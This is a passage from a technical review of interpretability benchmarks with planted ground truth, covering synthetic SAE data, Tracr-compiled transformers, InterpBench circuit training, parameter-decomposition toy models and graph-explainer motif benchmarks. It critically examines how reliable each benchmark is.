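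Neither benchmark has an offset this large. SynthSAEBench adds a constant vector of length 0.5 to activations whose average length is 28, and the simpler benchmark adds none. An SAE could do well on both and still lose most of its latents on AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues planted offsets of increasing size in synthetic data, confirmed that the number of dead latents rose as their formula predicted, and then compared γ with the initial death rate in 454 combinations of real networks and layers. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that never get a positive reading. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean from the activations before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

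### What each type of SAE can find

The planted features so far have all been directions that add together. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when features don't have this structure. They worked out what a concept must look like to fill the region of activation space in which a latent fires. They also designed a new SAE, SpaDE, for concepts that the usual types handle badly.

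| Type of SAE | A latent fires when | The concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | the activation is on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary can separate from all others |
| TopK | its reading is among the k highest | those that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | the activation is close to the latent's prototype | those that form clusters some distance apart |

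In SpaDE, each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and converts these distances into strengths that add up to 1. The closest prototypes get the highest strengths and most others get exactly zero. The number of active latents can vary, unlike in TopK.

One experiment placed six round clusters in a plane, each standing for a concept. Their centres were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from it. The three outer centres form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others. A ReLU latent that fires for an inner cluster must therefore also fire for at least one outer cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did moderately badly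 on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, though it sometimes split a single cluster between latents.

Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, whose points varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK used the same number of latents, k, for every cluster, and its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. For the 6-dimensional cluster, a k of 8 was enough. The other three types of autoencoder used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% in nearly all cases. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE used for each cluster was almost equal to the cluster's number of dimensions.

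These results show that a mismatch between the SAE and the data can hide a concept. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is a better SAE, because the first test matches its design. When clusters are round and equal in size and spread, the most accurate way to classify a point is to find the nearest centre, and SpaDE's encoder is built to compare distances. Each point also belongs to exactly one concept, whereas an activation in SynthSAEBench contains about 34 features at once. The paper doesn't test SpaDE on sums of many features, as a crossed design would.

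Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by distance, that they focused on concepts that exclude each other, and that they do not propose SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. They also tested it on networks whose activations they had not designed. One was a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1, and ReLU and JumpReLU did worse. The researchers chose the other SAEs' settings using their F1 scores but reused SpaDE's settings from the earlier experiments, which gave the other SAEs one advantage. SpaDE also had the highest F1 scores on DINOv2, a vision model, for ten classes of images.

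The grammar and image results are better evidence than the clusters alone, because nobody arranged the activations to suit SpaDE. But the researchers still chose which concepts to score. Each word in the artificial grammar has one part of speech, and each image has one class label, so the concepts are again mutually exclusive. SpaDE may be less useful for features that often occur together, such as a text being in French and about law.

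### Testing the scores used on real models

Real models have no planted features to check against, so researchers judge SAEs trained on them by indirect scores. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. Automated interpretability scores test whether one language model can use another's description of a latent to predict when that latent fires. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can classify texts, for example by sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents changes one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

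Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores with the partly random SAEs described earlier. They made three versions, each with a different restriction, and trained everything else normally on Gemma-2-2B's activations for 500 million tokens (pieces of text) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

| Version | What is random | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
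|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions must stay near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers go somewhat too far in concluding that the random versions match fully trained SAEs. Their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each score (the frozen decoder for probing, the soft-frozen decoder for editing), but no single version comes close on every score. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps are often small, though, and someone who saw only the probing score of 0.69 would not guess that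 the decoder was random.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a good deal about real features. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any such direction reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero. But a direction can stay within the limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31, and it lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

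An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* helps to explain the frozen decoder's results. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, giving each latent another latent's direction. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both scores use only the latents' firing patterns, which come from the encoder. Korznikov and colleagues still trained the encoder when they froze the decoder, so a good probing score is not surprising. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of probing, and the gap to the trained SAE was larger in that case. Even so, Chanin found that an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing in the same experiment, so a score in the 0.70s is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

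Baselines can show that a score is too generous, but not whether it ranks SAEs correctly. Chanin used SynthSAEBench for that. The experiment trained 35 SAEs of five types, ranked them by how well they had recovered the planted features, and compared this ranking with those from synthetic versions of three scores. In addition to sparse probing, these were two scores based on switching latents off:

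- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as using gender to predict profession. It switches off the N latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the N latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as one profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the others.

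The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse. The probing row covers single features that the SAEs were large enough to represent.

| Score | Usual setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | +0.49 (16 latents) | +0.76 (4 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | +0.60 (500 latents) |
| SCR | +0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |

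SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting, but Chanin's oracle baseline scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The oracle is an SAE built with the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. Sparse probing was less flawed, but with 16 latents it could hardly distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

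These checks also depend on the synthetic data, and Chanin repeated them with three other generators. For SCR at its usual setting, the correlation was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin takes this as a sign that SCR is unreliable, but the differences could be partly chance because each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. Five items in random order have a rank correlation of +0.90 or more about 4% of the time.

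The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because it draws on both synthetic data and a real language model. Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean the SAEs were getting worse while their reconstructions improved. Automated interpretability and causal editing can't be checked on both synthetic data and a real model, because they need features that have a meaning in ordinary language, and the features in SynthSAEBench are random directions that don't stand for anything.

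## Compiled transformers as tests of circuit discovery

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the features a network represents, and circuit discovery to find the components that carry out a computation and the connections between them. To test circuit discovery, they need a whole network whose workings they know, not just artificial activations. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The circuits in these compiled networks are unusually easy to find. A later benchmark, InterpBench, therefore trains more natural networks to contain the same circuits, but its training procedure closely resembles the methods the benchmark is meant to test.

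### From a program to weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) take turns reading from this stream and adding to it. Attention heads move information between positions by taking weighted averages, while MLPs work on one position at a time.

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's components. An operation applied to each token separately becomes an MLP. A "select" operation chooses which positions to look at, an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions, and the two together become an attention head.

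Lindner and colleagues' main example is frac_prevs, a three-line program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". This is what it does with the input "x a c x":

| Line of code | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | first MLP | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | second attention layer (weights) | each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
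| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | second attention layer (averaging) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with the tokens and their positions as inputs.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head. The MLP for is_x works as a lookup table.
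4. Assign the components to layers. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, so is_x goes into the first MLP and frac_prevs into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP have nothing to do.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. In this model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the inputs, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.
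6. Write out the weight matrices.

The attention head has to approximate a yes-or-no selection with weights that vary smoothly. Tracr multiplies the head's scores by 100 before converting them into weights, so the selected positions share almost all the weight equally. At the fourth position, each of the four tokens gets a weight of about 1/4, so the weighted average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is about 1/2.

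The compiler records which component of this network computes each variable, and no training takes place that could change those assignments, so nobody has to interpret the network to find its circuit.

### Searching by intervention

A researcher without that record could look for the circuit by activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation and checking whether the output changes. On the input "c x a a", the correct output of frac_prevs is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Copying the first MLP's activations from this run into the run on "x a c x" changes the output to those same values, which shows that the first MLP matters. Copying the output of the first attention layer or the last MLP changes nothing, because both always add zero.

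Researchers can also replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. All these replacements are known as ablations.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the network and works backwards from the output. At each connection it compares two differences from the original network's output: D, with the connections deleted so far, and D_new, with this connection deleted as well. It deletes the connection permanently if

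D_new − D < τ,

where τ is a threshold chosen by the user. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. To score the method, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of true connections found against the share of other connections wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

Compiled networks suit this kind of search well. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, so no features are in superposition. Connections outside the circuit have exactly zero effect, so the search doesn't have to distinguish small effects from large ones.

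ACDC nevertheless did badly on two compiled networks when it used activations from other inputs. With zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly:

| Task | Network | AUC with activations from other inputs | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | compiled | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list | compiled | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
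| Completing Python documentation | small language model | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with "Ann". Someone who looked only at the compiled networks would choose zeros, which gave worse results on all three language-model tasks.

The reason is probably that a swap between inputs reveals only what differs between them. The attention pattern in frac_prevs depends only on position, which is the same for all inputs of the same length. So Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the second input to recover any components that depend only on position. Zeroing removes everything a connection carries, whether or not it varies between inputs. This does little other damage in a compiled network, but in a trained network it can push activations far outside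 their normal range.

The score of 0.20 looks worse than guessing, but that may be partly because of the scoring rule, which joined the measured points on the curve by the most pessimistic path. The list-reversing circuit has 15 connections. Under this rule, a method would score 0.20 if it found three of them without a false alarm and the rest only by including every connection in the model. Joining the points with straight lines would give the same method 0.60.

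The language-model scores are also uncertain, because the "true" circuits came from earlier researchers' analyses. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They reduced frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. A compressed sorting network also sorted nearly perfectly, but the compiler's record no longer described it exactly, because it stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for every position, as the original did.

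Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained new transformers and checked their internal workings during training. The benchmark has 86 networks, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assigned each component of the known circuit to one or more components of the network and left the others outside the circuit. Training then used the same swaps as activation patching.

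Let H be the known model, N the new network, and b and s two inputs. Write Swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on b when component V has the activation it would have on s. The interchange-intervention loss is the sum, over pairs of inputs, of

Loss(Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, Π(V))),

where Π(V) is the part of N assigned to V. This trains N to respond to a swap inside the circuit just as H does.

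The interchange-intervention loss does not check components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose that this component computes 3x + 2, the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds up all three. On an input of 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping in the circuit component's activation from an input of 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as intended. But swapping in the second component's activation from that input, which the loss never tests, gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, even though that component is supposed to be irrelevant to the output.

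The strictness loss adds the missing check. It is the sum of

Loss(y_b, Swap(N, b, s, U)),

where U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for b. A third loss trains the network to give correct answers when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues call the whole procedure strict interchange intervention training.

They evaluated it on 17 networks, 16 from Tracr programs plus the IOI network. Swapping any component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs. In 11 of the networks, swapping any component in the circuit changed almost every output. Without the strictness loss, many components outside the circuit had large effects.

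Other ablations gave less reassuring results. In one network, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. Replacing outside components with their averages had little effect when done one at a time, but replacing them all at once was damaging. For the trained version of frac_prevs, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right fraction, and 84% stayed within 0.25. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%.

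Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the zeroing results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Replacing many activations at once can also create combinations the network never encounters in normal use. Another possible explanation is that components outside the circuits compensate for one another when only one changes. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random selection of these components together when training 69 later networks.

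### How natural are the trained networks?

To check realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. They ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and measured the accuracy that remained. They also compared the distributions of weights for the frac_prevs task:

| Network | Correlation with ordinary network's accuracy | Divergence from ordinary network's weight distribution |
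|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 0.57 | 6.87 |
| Trained with strictness loss | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Trained without strictness loss | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The trained networks are clearly more natural than the compiled ones. The strictness loss may make them slightly less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion. ACDC also tended to score higher on the compiled networks, which suggests that circuits are harder to find in the trained ones.

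Neither check provides much evidence about language models. Shuffling a network's weights would destroy its computation but leave the distribution of weights unchanged. The ordinary networks in the comparison were also small and each performed a single task, so resembling them is a modest standard. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on such small networks may not hold for larger ones.

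### Rankings in 2024 and since

InterpBench's 2024 ranking compared ACDC with two other families of methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that keeps as few components or connections as possible while preserving the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every swap at once. For each swap, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a small change at that point. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several intermediate points, which makes the estimate more accurate.

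The table below compares ACDC with the other methods on the 16 networks from Tracr programs. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 74% |
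| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 56% |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.03 | 54% |

ACDC was clearly better than plain EAP and component-level probing, but barely better than the other two. With 16 scores per method, the unpaired test that the paper names could not plausibly produce a p-value of 0.03 alongside a 54% chance. The p-values probably come from a paired test, which can detect a small lead if it is consistent across networks.

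Plain EAP may have done badly because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap test. EAP relies on gradients, so it would struggle on these networks for a reason that may not apply to language models.

Later results support this suspicion. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four language models and on one planted network made in the style of InterpBench. The language models have no known circuits, so the benchmark keeps only a proposed circuit active, replaces everything else with activations from a second input, and measures how much of the original behaviour survives. If m is the model's preference for the correct answer, the faithfulness of a circuit is

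f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference. The score below is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The AUC for the planted network measures how well each method identified the true connections, so higher is better. All results are for the IOI task. Information flow routes is the only method that doesn't use activations from a second input.

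| Method | AUC, planted network | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

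One version of EAP-IG interpolates between activations, and the other interpolates between inputs. The version that interpolates between inputs did best on average across the language models and tasks. Plain EAP was competitive, although it did badly on InterpBench. Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC, and they found exact patching too slow for the larger models.

The planted network also did not show a large difference between two methods. Information flow routes compares a component's output with the next component's input and makes no interventions. It tied with the inputs version of EAP-IG on the planted network, so that result would not have helped a researcher choose between them. But it was far worse than EAP-IG on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, and on the same task in two larger models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, it was worse than random scores. One planted network is not enough to show whether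 such tests are generally misleading, and its scores measure something different from the scores on the other models.

The language-model circuits were also scored with a technique used to find some of them. Circuits found by replacing activations with those from a second input scored better than circuits found by replacing them with averages. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this because the scoring also replaces activations with those from a second input.

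More recent entries have improved on single methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition using the same benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

### A match that remains in InterpBench

ACDC deletes a connection if replacing its activation with one from another input barely changes the output. The strictness loss trains the model so that almost the same replacement, made in components outside the circuit, also barely changes the output. Gupta and colleagues do not discuss this as a possible bias in their ranking, but it resembles an inverse crime, because the same kind of intervention is used to plant the circuit and to recover it.

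The match makes the circuits stand out far more than they seem to in a language model. In InterpBench's IOI network, swapping the median circuit component changed 99% of outputs, and swapping any component outside the circuit changed at most 0.1%. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, swapping a component of the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed changed 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for other components. These averages exclude one MLP of uncertain status that changed nearly all outputs. The difference may be small because the proposed circuit is wrong, but GPT-2 may also spread the task over many components that can partly replace one another. A method could do very well on InterpBench without being able to find a circuit spread out in that way.

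One reply is that the match is only a matter of definition. If a circuit consists of the components whose swaps change the output, then a network trained to satisfy that definition contains the planted circuit. This reply is fair when components are swapped one at a time, but weaker for circuits in general, because zeroing components or replacing several at once changes which ones appear to matter.

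The match doesn't guarantee a high score either. Exact patching measures the effect of each swap directly, yet it scored worse than random on Mueller and colleagues' planted network. They suggest they may have used too few examples, and that testing connections separately can miss what happens when several change together. ACDC's lead on InterpBench therefore can't be attributed to the match alone. Testing the methods on circuits planted without swaps would help show how much the match contributed.

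### The defence of compiled models

Compiled networks let researchers calibrate an interpretability method and discover how it fails. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without known answers to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at familiar shapes. They never presented compiled networks as substitutes for language models. They warn that a method could exploit the networks' simplicity, and they treat success as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

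ACDC's results support the argument about calibration. Tests on the compiled networks showed how strongly the algorithm depends on the choice of replacement activation. Because the circuits were known, the low scores could not be attributed to errors in the reference circuits.

It is less clear that every useful method must pass the minimum bar, but Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. They assembled 121 RASP programs with their compiled networks for such tests. People wrote many of the programs by hand because GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 right. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are so unlike trained ones.

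ACDC complicates their argument. With activations from other inputs, it scored between 0.85 and 0.98 on the language-model tasks but only 0.68 and 0.20 on the compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues had noted that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. A failure on a compiled network is therefore a reason to investigate the method, but not always to reject it.

Known circuits also let researchers measure completeness, which is whether a method has found every component that matters. If either of two components can do a job alone, a proposed circuit containing only one of them may reproduce the output perfectly. Mueller and colleagues included a planted network in their benchmark because they had no practical way to count the missing components in a language model.

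## Networks that did not learn the mechanism their designers planted

Tracr writes a network's weights directly, and InterpBench uses strict interchange intervention training to force a chosen circuit into a network. In many other planted benchmarks, the designers choose only the task and the data, train a network in the ordinary way, and assume it learns the mechanism they expected. But ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, and several mechanisms can often produce them. If the network learns a different mechanism, the benchmark's answer key is wrong, and a method can score well by reporting the expected mechanism or badly by reporting the real one.

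### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Sparse autoencoders break up a network's activations, whereas APD breaks up its weights. It learns a set of components with three properties:

- Together they add up to the network's weights.
- Only a few of them are needed for any one input.
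- Each is simple, which means that its matrices have low rank (they act along only a few independent directions).

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. The user sets k, the number to keep.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three types of small network that they described as having known "ground truth mechanisms". One had to compute ReLU(x), which is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, separately for each of 100 inputs. It had only 50 neurons, each computing a single ReLU. Most inputs were zero at any given time, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

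A naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, since negative inputs cause no error and the squares of positive ones average 1/3. Averaged over all 100 functions, the naive loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were shared among all 100 functions. Researchers call this computation in superposition, where a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by relying on few inputs being active at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might be doing something subtly different, which they called "compressed computation". They still expected APD to find 100 mechanisms, one for each function.

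APD found a component for each function, and each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. Switching off half the components barely changed the output as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed on. Some components also partly handled a second function, though the researchers thought better settings might fix this.

### Where the advantage came from

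The network represents each input by a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the network reads each output along the same direction as the matching input. The target for each output is x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x, so the neurons apparently only need to add ReLU(x).

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons had a second job. If W_E is the matrix whose columns are the random directions, the network's output is

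ŷ = W_Eᵀ(W_E x + W′_out ReLU(W′_in W_E x))

= W_EᵀW_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in x),

where W_in = W′_in W_E and W_out = W_EᵀW′_out. The neurons produce only the last term. Subtracting the other term from the target x + ReLU(x) gives what they have to supply:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

and I is the identity matrix. M would be zero if the random directions were exactly perpendicular, but they overlap slightly, with cosine similarities of around 0.03 in size. For example, if two directions have a similarity of 0.03, an input of 1 on the first adds 0.03 to the second output, and the neurons have to supply −0.03 to cancel it.

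Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. The advantage returned when they filled M with random numbers. It grew with the standard deviation of those numbers up to about 0.03 and shrank beyond that.

One possible defence was that the mixing only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. To test this, the researchers trained a network with mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. The loss immediately returned to the naive level.

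They found that the network's neurons mostly use the 50 directions that M stretches most, though they did not fully work out how the network exploits M. A simplified calculation suggests why this helps. It assumes that only one input is active at a time and that W_in has no negative entries, which is nearly true of the trained network. A negative input then switches off every neuron. For a positive input, the neurons act as a single matrix, W_out W_in, which has to approximate I + M. With 50 neurons, it can do so along only 50 of the 100 independent directions.

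If M is zero, every direction matters equally, and dropping any 50 gives the naive loss of 0.0833. Otherwise, I + M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can lower its loss by dropping the 50 that matter least. This reduction at first grows in proportion to the size of M, while the added loss from ignoring Mx for negative inputs grows with the square of that size. For a random symmetric M, the total loss is lowest, at about 0.063, when the standard deviation is about 0.028. The networks that Bhagat and colleagues trained reached a similar loss of about 0.06.

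The calculation also casts doubt on how Braun and colleagues chose the original network. They used 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive loss at that width, while narrower streams caused too much interference. That width gives M a standard deviation of about 0.03, close to the best value. By choosing a network that beat the naive loss, they may have selected the amount of mixing that helped most. Retraining without the residual connection would have revealed the problem before anyone ran APD.

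This undermines the claim that the right description was known, though it doesn't prove that APD described the network wrongly. The test was also easier than it looked. When only one input is active, only one column of W_in affects the neurons. Splitting W_in into its 100 columns therefore satisfies all three of APD's requirements for that matrix in any network that responds to all 100 inputs, whether or not the network computes in superposition.

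### A second method disagrees about the output weights

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), who had all worked on APD, applied a new method, SPD, to the same network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns to predict how important each piece is for a given input. It then shrinks the less important pieces by random amounts and trains the rest to keep the output unchanged. A penalty on predicted importance stops SPD from treating every piece as important. The user no longer has to choose k.

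SPD and APD both found 100 parts in W_in, one for each input. Their results differed for W_out, which carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD had split W_out into about 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces that were active together, which the researchers interpreted as a single component covering the whole matrix. They concluded that APD's split was wrong and was caused by a poorly chosen k.

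They have some evidence for this. SPD's pieces match the network's weights more closely, and they don't partly handle a second function, as some of APD's did. But the researchers write that they were at first unsure which answer to expect for W_out. SPD's result helped them decide, so that result isn't an independent test of SPD.

The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is too strong, SPD splits W_out into roughly one piece per input, much as APD did, but the reconstruction is then poor. Running either method at several settings would show which parts of its decomposition are stable.

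### A more suitable toy network

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (July 2026) built a version that does seem to share its neurons among all 100 functions. They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error (L4 loss). When they used the usual squared error (L2 loss) without the residual connection, the network still learned 50 functions and ignored the rest. Heimersheim had also worked on the original network and the paper that criticised it.

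Suppose one network has an error of 1 on 50 of 100 functions and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.7 on all 100. Their total squared errors are almost equal, at 50 and 49, but their fourth-power totals are 50 and about 24, so L4 loss strongly favors spreading the error out.

The network trained with L4 loss learned all 100 functions about equally well. Its L4 loss was about 1/28 of the naive solution's. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, had a similar effect.

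They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so the active neurons identify which input was on. To check this, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's codeword, and in every case the strongest output was then the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from hand-designed codewords and three adjustable numbers, and its loss was only about 12% higher than the trained network's.

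Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on this network. It is a better candidate for a ground truth because they studied the trained network before using it as one. They still can't fully explain why the weights vary in strength within a codeword. Knowing the codewords also doesn't settle whether W_out should count as one component or many, which APD and SPD disagreed on.

A good theory of how a network could solve a task may not predict what training produces. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on 100 yes-or-no inputs to report whether both inputs in each pair were on. Theorists had proposed solutions in which each neuron reads only a few inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron read every input and contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. An answer key based on the theory would have marked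 a correct description of these networks as wrong.

### Planted motifs in graph networks

Researchers who study graph neural networks (GNNs) had already run into this problem. A GNN classifies graphs, such as molecules (atoms joined by bonds), or the nodes within them. An explainer highlights the part of the graph responsible for a prediction. To test explainers, researchers often attach a small pattern called a motif to a random base graph and let the motif determine the label. The motif might be a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of nodes. An explainer scores well if it highlights the motif.

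In 2021, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued that the planted motif can be the wrong standard for judging an explanation, because the GNN may use only part of it or none of it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of their examples. A GNN might predict one class by default and switch only when it finds the motif for the other. It might need only part of a motif. It might also have learned the task badly, in which case a poor explanation could come from the network rather than the explainer.

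Later work found some of these problems in practice. *DT+GNN* (2022) built a GNN out of decision trees so that people could read its rules. On a benchmark that asks whether a graph contains a house or a ring, the GNN learned to recognise only houses and classified everything else as a ring. An explainer that highlighted the ring would have scored well, although the network had no rule for recognising rings. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a square or a triangle alone usually led to the same prediction as the whole house. An explainer that highlighted only the square would have scored lower for leaving out nodes the network didn't need.

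In the strongest example, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the type of base graph predicted the label, so a GNN could rely on the base graph and use the motif less. PGExplainer, a popular explainer, gave much the same explanations for the GNN trained on these data as for one trained on unbiased data, and it still mostly highlighted the motif. It would have scored well against the planted motif despite failing to reveal the GNN's bias.

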